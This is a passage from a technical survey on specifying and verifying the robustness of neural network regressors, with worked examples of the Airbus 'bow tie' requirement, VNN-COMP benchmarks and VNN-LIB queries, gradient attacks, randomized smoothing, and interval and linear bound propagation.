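- **Un-robustness grade** is the largest distance between the undisturbed signal and the edge of the output range, divided by the tolerance. A grade above 1 means that at least one time step failed.

In their example, with a tolerance of 0.0233, 95 of the 100 steps passed, so the percentage robustness was 95%. At the worst step the signal was 0.7057 and the lower output bound was 0.6695, which gives a grade of 0.0362/0.0233, or about 1.55. With a tolerance of 0.0389, the same output range passed at every step. (The paper labels 0.7057 the lower limit of the permitted range, but the pass at 0.0389 is only possible if it is the signal itself.)

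Percentage robustness is the share of time steps that passed for one signal and one fault, so a score of 95% does not mean that the system works 95% of the time. If the controller malfunctions whenever a single value is out of range, even 99% is a failure. The grade measures how serious the worst violation is, so the two scores are more useful together.

### A fixed tolerance or the smallest one that holds

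A fixed δ gives the yes-or-no answer required for certification. Mohr and colleagues instead fixed ε and looked for a δ that held for every input in a chosen set. The smallest such δ is the largest worst-case deviation in that set. This approach works even if a reasonable tolerance is not yet known, and it lets developers compare networks, as Mohr and colleagues did.

A tool that only returns yes or no can still find the smallest δ by repeated halving. If the worst-case deviation lies between 0 and 2, eight queries narrow it to an interval less than 0.01 wide.

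One can also fix δ and find the largest permissible ε. The example network's worst-case deviation is 6ε − 0.2 once ε exceeds 0.05, so for δ = 0.5 the largest permissible ε is 0.7/6, or about 0.117. This form is often the most useful for an engineer choosing instruments, because it gives the accuracy the instruments must have.

### A limit on the slope

A deviation limit treats all changes within the perturbation set alike, however small they are. A Lipschitz condition limits the change in proportion to the distance:

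|f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ L‖x′ − x‖.

The Lipschitz condition with L = δ/ε implies the deviation limit, because ‖x′ − x‖ is at most ε, but the converse is false. For example, a network whose output jumps by 0.9 when an input moves by 0.01 can still satisfy the deviation limit with δ = 1.0 and ε = 0.2. The Lipschitz condition, with L = 5, would allow a change of only 0.05 over that distance.

The stricter Lipschitz condition suits physical quantities that should respond smoothly, and cases where the size of the input error is unknown. Its drawback is that a model can fail it because of a steep step too small to matter in practice. Verification tools can also be unable to express the condition. *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) describes networks that were trained for a Lipschitz condition but verified against a plain deviation limit, because the formula could not include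 the distance between the inputs.

Many definitions apply the Lipschitz condition to every pair of inputs in a region, not just to pairs that include x. In the example with ε = 0.2, L = 5 is enough for changes from the centre. But where the network equals 4x₂ − 2x₁, two inputs can produce outputs that differ by six times the distance between them, so applying the condition to all pairs requires L = 6.

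Global robustness extends a deviation limit to all pairs of inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts this property, which relates two runs of the network, with local robustness, which concerns a single reference input. For the example network and ε = 0.2, the global worst-case deviation is 6 × 0.2 = 1.2, compared with a local worst case of 1.0 at (0.9, 1.0). A global guarantee covers unseen readings, but the steepest part of the network determines the worst-case deviation, even if real inputs rarely fall there.

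### Airbus's bow tie

Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues (2024), in *Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance*, combined several of these choices in a requirement for networks under development at Airbus. The networks predict 81 stresses in an aircraft structure from 216 loads, as a fast substitute for a slow simulation. The rule compares each prediction with the network's own prediction at the original input:

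- Each input may vary by up to 5% of its own value, independently of the others.
- If |fᵢ(x)| is at most 10, output i may move by at most 1 in either direction.
- If |fᵢ(x)| is above 10, output i may move by at most 5% of |fᵢ(x)|.

All 81 outputs must stay within their limits. Ducoffe and colleagues call this requirement the "bow tie" because of the shape of the limits when plotted against the prediction, with a "knot" of constant width around zero and "wings" that widen on both sides. The knot keeps the tolerance from vanishing near zero, as a purely relative tolerance would. They based the numbers in the requirement on the advice of aircraft structure experts.

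The tolerance drops from 1 to 0.5 at a prediction of 10 and does not return to 1 until the prediction reaches 20. Taking the larger of 1 and 5% of the prediction would avoid the drop.

| Prediction | Bow-tie tolerance | Larger of 1 and 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 10.1 | 0.505 | 1 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 20 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 5 | 5 |

This drop may be part of the reason why most of the violations that Ducoffe and colleagues found had predictions above 10 in size.

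### A linear model that fails

The bow tie matches a 5% change in the inputs with a 5% change in the output. This is exactly right for some linear models. For example, if ŷ = x₁ + x₂ and the input is (100, 80), the output is 180. The inputs can change by up to 5 and 4, so the output can change by up to 9, which is 5% of 180.

The model ŷ = x₁ − x₂ outputs 20 at the same input. Its output can still change by 9, but the rule allows a change of only 1. The model therefore exceeds the limit by a factor of nine, even though it is simple and smooth.

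For a linear model ŷ = β·x without a constant, the worst-case deviation is 5% of |β₁x₁| + … + |βₙxₙ|, while the tolerance in the wings is 5% of |β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ|. The two are equal only if all the non-zero terms have the same sign. When large terms nearly cancel, the deviation can be many times the tolerance.

Retraining would not help here. Suppose the stress really is the difference between the two loads, so that the linear model is perfectly accurate. Then only an inaccurate network can pass the rule. The true stress at (95, 84) is 11, but a network that predicts 20 at the original input must predict at least 19 at (95, 84) to pass, an error of at least 8.

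A failure may therefore come from the requirement rather than the network. Ducoffe and colleagues conclude that looser limits deserve investigation. One way to test whether the requirement is at fault is to run the original simulation on the changed inputs from a counterexample. If the simulated stress also changes by more than the tolerance, no accurate network can pass.

The right remedy depends on what the 5% represents. If it represents real variation in two loads that rise and fall together, the perturbation set is too large. When both loads rise by 5%, the difference goes from 20 to 21, which is exactly what the rule allows. If the 5% represents independent sensor errors, the stress really is uncertain by 9, and the remedy is better sensors or a wider tolerance.

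### Properties in the verification competition

VNN-COMP, the annual competition that includes the LinearizeNN problems, has other regression benchmarks, but only some of their properties are deviation limits. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current set in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

**Remaining useful life.** Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment maker, contributed three networks that estimate how long a mechanical component will last. Each takes between 400 and 800 inputs, mostly sensor readings from a window of time. The benchmark has three kinds of property:

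- Robustness: between 2 and 16 inputs vary by 5% to 40% around a test input, and the estimate must stay close to the original one.
- Monotonicity: inputs shift by 5% to 20% from a test input, and the estimate must not move in the wrong direction.
- If-then: whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges, the estimate must lie in an expected range.

Monotonicity covers important errors that a deviation limit misses, such as a remaining-life estimate that rises slightly as a bearing wears out but stays well within δ. The if-then properties have no reference input, so they can cover much larger regions. The robustness properties allow at most 16 of several hundred inputs to change, so a proof covers a few bad readings but not noise in all of them. Outside the competition, *IPC Project ForMuLA*, by Collins Aerospace and the European aviation safety regulator EASA, applied formal methods to a remaining-life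 estimator for bearings and linked stability and robustness to certification objectives.

**Learned database indexes.** The NN4Sys benchmark includes networks that predict a record's position in a database from its key. Each property requires the prediction for any key in a given interval to fall within a given interval of positions. This bounds the error relative to the true position, which is available from the database. A lookup then only has to search as far as the maximum error on either side of the prediction. Other NN4Sys networks estimate how many results a query will return or help choose the quality of a video stream, and their properties include monotonicity as well as error bounds. A practical index uses several small networks in a tree, but NN4Sys uses one larger network because verification tools struggle with the switching between small ones. A proof for the larger network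 therefore does not apply to the tree used in practice.

**Power flow.** The ml4acopf benchmark concerns networks that predict solutions to an optimisation problem in running an electricity grid: how to set the generators for a given demand. Here it doesn't matter how far the prediction moves, as long as the grid can operate that way. The properties therefore limit how badly the prediction violates four kinds of constraint:

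- the power flowing into and out of each point in the grid must balance;
- the flow on each line must stay within its thermal limits;
- each generator must stay within its capacity;
- each voltage must stay within its permitted range.

A second part of the network calculates these violations from the predicted solution. The tool must prove that they stay below a threshold while demand varies around a case with a known solution. The proposers admit that the variation in demand does not exactly match physical laws. They also chose the size of the variation and the threshold so that a simple search for counterexamples would find none. Numbers chosen this way are good for testing verification tools, but they are not a standard for grid safety.

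### Handing the requirement to a tool

A robustness requirement must hold for every input in a set, but verification tools search for a single input with certain properties, and VNN-LIB, the standard query language, can only express that kind of search. The user therefore has to negate the requirement by hand, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out.

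For the example network with ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.5, the requirement is that f(x′) stays between 1.5 and 2.5. Its negation is that some permitted input gives an output of 1.5 or less, or 2.5 or more. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define the latest version of the language, in which the query looks like this after a line with the version number:

```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
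  (declare-output Y real [1]))

(assert (>= X[0] 0.7))
(assert (<= X[0] 1.1))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.8))
(assert (<= X[1] 1.2))
(assert (or (<= Y[0] 1.5) (>= Y[0] 2.5)))
```

If some input satisfies every line, the query is satisfiable and that input is a counterexample. Otherwise, the query is unsatisfiable and the requirement holds. Here the query is satisfiable, and one counterexample is (1.1, 0.8), where the output is 1.0.

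Two mistakes can make a bad network look good. If the user forgets to negate the requirement and asks for an output between 1.5 and 2.5, the original input already satisfies the query, and a reader may mistake "satisfiable" for success. If the user writes "and" instead of "or" in the last line, no output can satisfy it, so every network passes.

Strictly, the last line should use < and > instead of ≤ and ≥, because the exact negation of "at most δ" is "more than δ". The difference matters in borderline cases. With δ = 1.0, the example network meets the requirement because its lowest output is exactly 1.0, but a query for an output of 1.0 or less still returns (1.1, 0.8) as a "counterexample". Solvers based on linear programming generally need ≤ and ≥. This version can reject a network whose output changes by exactly δ, but it won't accept one whose output changes by more.

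Rounding causes similar problems because computers do not calculate exactly. The type "real" in the query allows the tool to assume exact arithmetic. In earlier competitions, a counterexample could violate the stated limits by a small margin and still count, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both answers could be accepted as correct. Ladner and colleagues explain that since 2026 the input must satisfy its limits exactly. A counterexample whose output misses the required range by up to 0.0001 still earns points but cannot overturn another tool's proof.

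With many outputs, the last line of the query lists every way to fail. The bow tie needs two alternatives for each of the 81 outputs, one for too low and one for too high, or 162 in total. Ducoffe and colleagues gave each alternative an on/off variable and required at least one of these variables to be on. The division into knot and wings does not complicate the query, because the network's original predictions are known in advance and each limit is therefore a fixed number. If the original prediction is 20, for example, the output fails at 19 or less and at 21 or more.

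Monotonicity and global robustness are harder to express because they compare two unknown inputs. The first version of VNN-LIB handled only one network with one input and one output, so users had to merge two copies of the network into a single file, as in the gliding-drone study. In VNN-LIB 2.0, a query can declare the same network twice, and the tool can reuse results from one copy for the other.

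Some verifiers do not easily accept regression queries. Bukhari and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN, which has repeatedly won VNN-COMP, did not suit their regression task without modification. The obstacle was probably practical rather than fundamental, since its developers entered it for every benchmark in 2026, including the regression ones.

### Normalised units

Developers usually rescale inputs and outputs before training, for example to the range 0 to 1. The ε and δ in a query then refer to the rescaled numbers. If the scaling is z = (x − m)/s, an error limit of ε in the original unit becomes ε/s, and the shift m has no effect.

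A single ε for all the rescaled inputs rarely matches the error limits of the real instruments. In the power-plant data, temperature spans about 35 °C and humidity about 75 percentage points, so after scaling to between 0 and 1, an ε of 0.02 means 0.7 °C and 1.5 points. The first section assumed error limits of 0.5 °C and 3 points, so this ε overstates the temperature error and halves the humidity error. The correct values are about 0.014 for temperature and 0.04 for humidity. The output spans 75.5 MW, so a tolerance of 2 MW becomes 2/75.5, or about 0.026.

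Percentages are riskier still, because they also depend on the shift. If the scaling subtracts the average, an average reading becomes 0, and a 5% limit allows no change. The inputs and outputs of the Airbus networks are normalised, so anyone reusing the limits of 10, 1 and 5% first needs to find out what one unit stands for.

Rescaling the inputs can also make ε look much smaller or larger than it is. Bukhari and colleagues calculated output bounds for their track-finding network with ε = 0.001 on the normalised image. If the pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image. Even so, the bounds on the horizontal coordinate ran from 9 to 107 in an image 112 pixels wide, and at ε = 0.01 they covered the whole image. The true output range may be much narrower, but bounds this wide cannot prove any useful tolerance in pixels.

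## Testing first: random sampling and gradient attacks

Looking for an input that violates a network's requirement is worthwhile before trying to prove that the requirement holds. Running a small network takes a fraction of a second, and one counterexample shows that the network fails. Anyone can check the counterexample by confirming that it lies in the perturbation set and running the network once. Verification tools often test before attempting a proof too. According to Kaulen and colleagues, NNV, one of the tools in VNN-COMP 2025, first simulates a fixed number of inputs and attempts a proof only if none of them violates the property.

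### Random sampling

The simplest search draws random inputs from the perturbation set, runs the network on each and records the lowest and highest outputs. For the example network at (0.9, 1.0) with ε = 0.2, the output falls below 1.5 only in a triangle at the corner (1.1, 0.8). The triangle covers about 10% of the square, so 30 uniform draws have a 95% chance of finding a counterexample to δ = 0.5.

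Finding the worst case takes much longer. The share of draws with outputs within t of the minimum is t²/2.56, for t up to 0.6, so one draw in 256 gives an output below 1.1 and one in 25,600 gives one below 1.01. The lowest output in 1,000 draws is typically about 1.04. Sampling can underestimate the worst-case deviation but never overestimate it.

With many inputs, the damaging region can become too small for random sampling to hit. For a linear regressor with equal coefficients, the following table gives the share of random draws from an L∞ ball that raise the prediction by at least half the worst-case deviation.

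| Number of inputs | Share of draws |
|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 24 |
| 10 | about 1 in 400 |
| 20 | about 1 in 33,000 |
| 100 | about 1 in 10¹⁹ |

Random changes mostly cancel, as in the first section, even though the coefficients of this model give the worst input immediately.

### Following the gradient

Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the network's slope to choose where to look. To push the output down within an L∞ ball:

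1. Start at the original input or at a random point in the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of f there.
3. Lower every input with a positive derivative by a fixed step, and raise every input with a negative one.
4. If an input has left its permitted range, move it back to the nearest limit. This is the projection.
5. Repeat, and keep the lowest output found.

Reversing the directions in step 3 makes the attack push the output up. Each step takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network, regardless of the number of inputs.

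In the example, suppose the step size equals the full radius of 0.2. The gradient at (0.9, 1.0) is (0, 2), so the first step leaves x₁ unchanged and lowers x₂, reaching (0.9, 0.8). There f = 1.4, which already refutes δ = 0.5. The gradient at this point is (−2, 4), so the second step raises x₁ to 1.1 and lowers x₂ to 0.6, and the projection returns x₂ to 0.8. At (1.1, 0.8) the output is 1.0, the true minimum. The upward search reaches the true maximum, f = 2.4, in one step at (0.9, 1.2).

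A single gradient search for the largest deviation in either direction, which maximizes (f(x′) − f(x))², never moves if it starts at the original input. The gradient of this objective is 2(f(x′) − f(x))·∇f(x′), which is zero when x′ = x.

Attacking the squared error against a true value y has a different flaw. The search begins by pushing the prediction further from y on whichever side it already lies, so it can miss a larger error on the other side. Suppose the true value in the example is 1.9. The prediction of 2.0 is slightly too high, so the search goes up and reaches 2.4, where the error is 0.5. A downward search would have found an error of 0.9.

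A network with several outputs needs two searches for each, which makes 162 per input for the Airbus bow tie. (Ducoffe and colleagues did include attacks in their procedure.)

PGD can also get stuck. If the downward search starts at a point where x₁ is below 0.8, x₂ falls to 0.8 and the search stops with f = 1.6, because the gradient is still (0, 2) and x₂ cannot go any lower. This happens for a quarter of random starting points. Ten random starts reduce the chance of missing the minimum to about one in a million, but in a larger network nobody knows in advance what share of starts will succeed, so serious attacks use many starts. To remove easily broken cases from a set of image-classification problems in VNN-COMP, the designers ran 100 steps from each of 1,000 starts.

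### Early attacks on regressors

Nguyen and Raff (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization*, tested attacks on regressors when most research concerned classifiers. Their networks had one hidden ReLU layer, as wide as the input. The attacker knew the network and could change each normalised input by up to 0.1, either in one gradient step or in ten PGD steps of 0.025. The attacker tried to increase the squared error against the true value, which Nguyen and Raff assumed stays the same under such small changes. Their PGD started from the original input, so it had the one-sided flaw described above and may have missed larger errors.

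In numerical computing, a calculation is unstable if a small change in its input can greatly change its result. Nguyen and Raff argued that training can produce a function that is unstable in this sense, and that attacks exploit the instability. A common defence for classifiers adds a penalty on the gradient during training. They thought this too strict for regression, where some change in the output is correct, so their own penalty tolerates as much change as the nearby training data show:

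1. For each training input, find its nearest neighbour in the training data. Note the distance between the two and the difference between their target values.
2. Draw 100 random points around the training input, within a chosen multiple of that distance.
3. Ignore the points where the prediction changes by no more than the difference in targets.
4. Square the remaining changes, average over all the points, and add a multiple of the result to the training loss.

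They called this adversarial numerical stability regularization (ANSR) and tried it on six targets from five public datasets. The table gives the mean squared error on test data, averaged over six retrained networks.

| Target | Inputs | No defence | No defence, under PGD | ANSR | ANSR, under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 13 | 14.7 | 48.9 | 14.8 | 25.0 |
| Murders per community | 101 | 1,840 | 2,010 | 252 | 287 |
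| Position of a CT slice in the body | 384 | 94 | 522 | 145 | 321 |
| Malware risk score | 482 | 0.067 | 0.322 | 0.062 | 0.251 |
| Ship's compressor decay | 16 | 0.00034 | 0.0173 | 0.00031 | 0.0118 |
| Ship's turbine decay | 16 | 0.00014 | 0.0132 | 0.00016 | 0.0127 |

Without a defence, the attack multiplied the compressor error by about 50. ANSR gave the lowest error under attack on every target except malware, where the gradient penalty did better. On the murder data, this was mainly because the ANSR network was more accurate before the attack, which raised its error by 14%, compared with 9% for the undefended network. On CT slices, ANSR halved the damage from the attack but made the error without an attack about 50% larger. For the turbine, the improvement was much smaller than the variation between retrained networks.

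The malware results also show that an attack can miss the worst case. For networks trained with the gradient penalty, the ten-step attack produced an error of 0.157 and the single-step attack produced 0.169, although both could reach the same inputs. When defences are compared by their error under attack, a defence may therefore look good only because the attack works badly on it.

Nguyen and Raff also checked whether the attacks did the most damage at inputs far from the training data. They found no consistent pattern. For the two ship targets, the most damaging attacks occurred at inputs with close neighbours, so testing only unusual inputs would have missed them.

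Later work by Yu and colleagues cited the link to numerical stability and replaced the squared-error loss with one that also encourages similar predictions for nearby inputs. Nguyen and Raff saw no obvious way to adapt classifiers' provable defences to regression, because those defences relied on the prediction not changing at all. Allowing the output to change within a set tolerance removes that obstacle, and researchers have since developed several kinds of guarantee for regressors.

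### The average error under random noise

For ordinary sensor noise, an engineer may care more about the typical error than the worst case. In *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, Levene and Harris (2026) add Gaussian noise to the numeric inputs of a whole dataset. The noise has a standard deviation of σ times the input's own standard deviation. The mean squared error varies with the noise drawn, and they define θ as the value it stays below with 95% probability. They estimate θ by Monte Carlo, using only the network's outputs.

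Their two regression examples have only 31 records and one input each, and they trained and tested the networks on the same records. One network predicts the US cancer death rate from the year, for 1990 to 2020. At σ = 0.055, which is about half a year, θ is twice the error without noise. At σ = 0.41, or just under four years, it is almost 18 times as large.

Levene and Harris also rank their five datasets by the shape of their θ-against-σ curves, after removing differences in height. The cancer network ranks first, although its error doubles at a lower σ than any other network's. The σ at which the error doubles is therefore more useful to an engineer than the ranking.

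θ is an average over a dataset, so a few very bad predictions can disappear in it. It also says little about the worst case, even for a single input. In the example network, 95% of uniform draws give an output above 1.36, but the minimum is 1.0.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing uses sampling to give a guarantee for a smoothed version of the original network f, not for f itself. The smoothed model g(x) averages the predictions of f over many copies of x, each with added Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. It changes more gradually than f because the distributions of noisy copies around two nearby inputs largely overlap.

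Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, turn this into a limit on the change in g. Let C be the variance of the noisy predictions at x. For a change d of L2 length ‖d‖,

|g(x + d) − g(x)| ≤ √C · √(e^(‖d‖²/σ²) − 1).

One way to see this is to treat moving the input as giving new weights to the same noisy predictions. The second factor is the standard deviation of those weights, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives the product. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for ‖d‖ gives the certified radius

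R = σ√(ln(1 + δ²/C)).

Zhang and Frank get a larger radius by also using G, the L2 length of the gradient of g. At radius R, the change in g is then at most

R·G + √(C − σ²G²) · √(e^(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ²).

The first term is the familiar linear estimate, and the second limits how far g can depart from it.

For the example network with σ = 0.2, the smoothed prediction at (0.9, 1.0) is 1.86, not 2.0. Here C ≈ 0.344 and G ≈ 2.82, so for δ = 0.5 the two formulas give radii of 0.148 and 0.151, while the true radius for g is about 0.158. These are L2 radii, so they do not cover the whole square of radius 0.2, whose corners are 0.28 from the centre. They also guarantee nothing about f, so an engineer who wants the guarantee has to deploy g, which means running the network thousands of times for each prediction.

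For a real network, C and G must be estimated from samples, so the certificate holds only with a chosen confidence, which was 90% in the main experiments. The confidence limits are approximate and become accurate as the sample grows. Zhang and Frank tested the method on a network that predicts the rotation angle of handwritten digits, with a tolerance of 10°. Over 100 images, the mean certified radius was 0.21 with the gradient and 0.09 without it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.21 allows all 784 pixels to change by 0.0075 each, about two brightness steps in an 8-bit image.

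They then tested their own certificates with PGD attacks, at a different noise level. For 2 of the 100 images, the attack found a violation inside the certified radius, in one case at only 0.39 times that radius. They attribute this to sampling error, and the test's confidence level allowed a 5% failure rate. For the 82 images where the attack found a violation within its search limit, the change it needed averaged 3.4 times the certified radius. Where the certificate holds, the true radius lies between the certified radius and the size of the change the attack found.

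An earlier approach puts a probability into the guarantee itself. Let p be the probability that a noisy prediction at x falls within an accepted range. Rekavandi, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *RS-Reg*, show that after any change of L2 length up to

σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(P)),

a noisy prediction still falls in that range with probability at least P, which the user chooses. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. For σ = 0.2, p = 0.95 and P = 0.8, the radius is 0.16.

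A single noisy prediction is a poor answer, and one extreme value can push a plain average out of the accepted range. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized α-Smoothing for Regression Models* (Rekavandi, Farokhi and colleagues, 2024) instead sorts the predictions, discards a share α from each end and averages the rest. With α = 0 this is the ordinary mean, and as α approaches one half it becomes the median, the version that *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark* (2024) describes. If no more than a share α of the predictions fall outside the range, trimming removes all of them, even if they are all on the same side. If each of 50 predictions has a 90% chance of being acceptable, the trimmed average is acceptable with probability at least 94% for α = 0.15 and 99% for α = 0.2.

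Rekavandi and colleagues tested this on a system that estimates a camera's position from an image, with tolerances of 1 or 5 metres. Most images received a certificate, but some with poor lighting or obstructed views did not. To convert an L2 radius to an L∞ radius, they divide it by the square root of the number of inputs. A 480 × 854 colour image has about 1.2 million inputs, so its L∞ radius is about 1,100 times smaller than its L2 radius.

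This approach centres the accepted range on the original network's prediction, although the smoothed model is the one used. Zhang and Frank centre theirs on g(x), which matches the requirement in the previous section. On the digits, they found a mean radius of 0.12 for the trimmed average and 0.21 for their own method. In a second test of estimating people's ages from photographs to within six years, the trimmed average gave no certificate for 59 of 100 images.

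### When a search finds nothing

If N independent random draws contain no counterexample, the user can say with 95% confidence that at most about 3/N of the perturbation set breaks the requirement. For 3,000 draws, that is 0.1%. This bound may be enough if the real errors are random and follow the same distribution as the draws, but it is poor evidence about the worst case. For the linear model with 20 inputs, 3,000 draws would usually contain no counterexample even if the tolerance were only half the worst-case deviation.

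A gradient search that finds no counterexample doesn't even give a percentage, because its points are not a random sample. The result is stronger evidence of robustness if the same attack, with the same settings, has found counterexamples in similar networks known to have them.

SobolBox, a tool in VNN-COMP 2025, counts a failed search for violations as a proof. It spreads sample points evenly through the perturbation set using a Sobol sequence, improves the most extreme ones with a local optimiser, and treats the lowest and highest outputs it finds as bounds. If these bounds meet the requirement, it reports that the requirement holds. Its own description calls this verdict "high-confidence but unsound".

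The organisers counted 55 incorrect results for SobolBox under the strict rule, and 437 when they also accepted counterexamples that missed the required output by up to a millionth. Both counts include missing counterexamples, and whether near misses should count is disputed. No other tool had more than 5 errors under the strict rule or 20 under the looser one. SobolBox's correct "holds" verdicts fell from 1,122 to 740 under the looser rule. This drop of 382 equals the rise in its errors, so near misses overturned about a third of those verdicts.

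The largest deviation a search finds is a lower bound on the worst case. PGD finds a deviation of 1.0 on the example network, so no correct upper bound can be smaller than 1.0. If a bounding method gives an upper bound of 1.0, the worst-case deviation is exactly 1.0.

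## Computing guaranteed bounds on the output

Bounding methods compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce over the perturbation set. This range is called an over-approximation because it may also contain outputs the network can't produce. It gives an upper bound on the worst-case deviation, whereas attacks give a lower bound.

If the whole computed range lies within the tolerance, the requirement holds for every permitted input. If part of it lies outside, the result is inconclusive. The example network's true output range at (0.9, 1.0) with ε = 0.2 is [1.0, 2.4]. A computed range of [0.9, 2.5] would prove the requirement for δ = 1.1 but not for δ = 1.0, although the network meets both.

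Most of the methods below avoid enumerating activation patterns, so they stay fast on networks with thousands of neurons. Given the hardness results in the second section, a fast method almost certainly must overestimate the maximum deviation on some networks. On the example network, the proved bound on the deviation ranges from 2.0 for the crudest method to 1.0, the exact maximum, for the best.

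### Lipschitz bounds

If L is a Lipschitz constant of the network, then f(x′) lies within Lε of f(x). The simplest way to find one is to multiply the norms of the layers. For L∞ changes, the norm of a layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix, because that is the most a neuron's input can change when each value feeding it changes by up to 1. A ReLU never enlarges a change, so its factor is 1.

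In the example, the rows of the first layer are (1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the absolute values in each row sum to 2. The output layer has weights 1, −3 and 1, whose absolute values sum to 5. The product of the two sums is 10, so changing each input by at most 0.2 moves the output by at most 10 × 0.2 = 2.0, and the output lies in [0, 4.0].

This bound is twice the true worst case of 1.0. The product combines the worst-case change for each layer, but no change in the two inputs can move all three hidden neurons by the full 2ε in the directions that change the output most. The product also treats every neuron as on. Because it doesn't depend on x, it gives ±2.0 everywhere, even where the true deviation is only 0.4.

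A local Lipschitz constant gives a tighter bound. The steepest gradient in the square of radius 0.2 is (−2, 4), with an L1 norm of 6, so the output deviates by at most 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 and lies in [0.8, 3.2].

Finding the largest gradient norm exactly is hard in a big network, because it depends on which neurons can be on together. A cheaper option is to bound each partial derivative separately. Write s₂ and s₃ for the states of the second and third neurons, 1 for on and 0 for off. The first neuron is always on in this square, so

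- ∂f/∂x₁ = 1 − 3s₂ − s₃, which lies between −3 and 1;
- ∂f/∂x₂ = 1 + 3s₂ + s₃, which lies between 1 and 5.

The largest sizes add up to 3 + 5 = 8, which gives ±1.6. The extra 2 comes from allowing both neurons to be on, which never happens because their inputs have opposite signs.

*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) ranks many such estimators by the strength of their guarantees. Fast-Lip works with the separate derivatives, as above. LipSDP uses a convex relaxation and gives much stronger guarantees, and LipMIP finds the exact constant for a ReLU network on a bounded region. CLEVER samples gradients and extrapolates from them to estimate the largest. Its estimate is often close but comes with no certificate, so it belongs with the tests in the previous section. A newer method, *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (2025), computes the region each layer's values can reach and uses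 it to narrow the range of slopes each activation function can have there.

Even the exact local Lipschitz constant gives a range that is too wide, because it applies the steepest slope in every direction and over the whole distance. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which uses linear relaxation, and compares it with Fast-Lip. The average L∞ radius Fast-Lip certified was about a quarter of CROWN's on a four-layer classifier of handwritten digits, and about a twentieth on a seven-layer classifier of colour images. Lipschitz bounds are a better fit when the requirement itself limits the slope.

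### Interval propagation

Interval bound propagation (IBP) pushes a range of values through the network instead of a single value. For each layer, it stores a centre μ and a radius r for every entry:

1. Through an affine map, the centre becomes Wμ + b and the radius becomes |W|r, where |W| is W with all its minus signs removed.
2. The lower and upper limits are the new centre minus and plus the new radius.
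3. The ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so applying it to both limits gives the limits after the activation.

Calculating the bounds takes roughly as much computation as running the network twice. In the example, the input intervals have centres 0.9 and 1.0, each with radius 0.2. The intervals for the three hidden neurons have centres 1.9, −0.1 and 0.1, each with radius 0.4.

| Neuron | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Weight | Contribution to the output |
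|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 to 2.3 | 1.5 to 2.3 | 1 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Second | −0.5 to 0.3 | 0 to 0.3 | −3 | −0.9 to 0 |
| Third | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 0 to 0.5 |
| Total | | | | 0.6 to 2.8 |

The range computed for each hidden neuron is exact, but the resulting output range is too wide. An output of 0.6 would need the first neuron at its minimum, which requires x₁ = 0.7, and the second at its maximum, which requires x₁ = 1.1. The method doesn't rule out this combination because it keeps only each neuron's range, not the neurons' dependence on the same inputs. This is called the dependency problem in interval arithmetic. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies in [0, 1], interval arithmetic gives [−1, 1].

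The local Lipschitz bound gave [0.8, 3.2], which has a tighter lower limit than IBP but a looser upper one. The overlap of guaranteed ranges is always guaranteed too, so the output must lie in [0.8, 2.8].

### Linear relaxation

Linear relaxation keeps track of shared inputs by enclosing the output between two linear functions of the inputs, instead of between two numbers. Because the ReLU is not linear, the method first encloses each ReLU between two straight lines.

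Suppose a neuron's input z lies between l and u. A stable neuron needs no approximation, because its ReLU is just z if l ≥ 0 and 0 if u ≤ 0. For an unstable neuron, with l < 0 < u, the ReLU runs from the point (l, 0) to the point (u, u), with a corner at the origin. It bends upwards, so it never rises above the chord that joins those two points. The chord climbs by u over a distance of u − l, which gives

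ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on the ReLU, because αz is at most z when z is positive and at most 0 when z is negative.

CROWN chooses α = 1 if u is at least |l| and α = 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the line and the ReLU. DeepPoly, which Mohr and colleagues applied to their stream-temperature networks, belongs to the same family of methods. For the example:

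| Neuron | Input range | Line above | Line below |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.5 to 2.3 | z₁ | z₁ |
| Second | −0.5 to 0.3 | 0.375z₂ + 0.1875 | 0 |
| Third | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.625z₃ + 0.1875 | z₃ |

The next step is to replace each ReLU in f = ReLU(z₁) − 3·ReLU(z₂) + ReLU(z₃) with one of its lines. For a lower bound on f, a neuron with a positive weight gets its lower line. A neuron with a negative weight gets its upper line, because the more it outputs, the lower f is:

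f ≥ z₁ − 3(0.375z₂ + 0.1875) + z₃.

Substituting z₁ = x₁ + x₂, z₂ = x₁ − x₂ and z₃ = x₂ − x₁ gives

f ≥ −1.125x₁ + 3.125x₂ − 0.5625.

The right-hand side is a linear model, so the exact answer from the first section applies. Its value at (0.9, 1.0) is 1.55, and it can fall by at most 0.2 × (1.125 + 3.125) = 0.85. The output is therefore never below 0.7.

For the upper bound, the lines swap roles:

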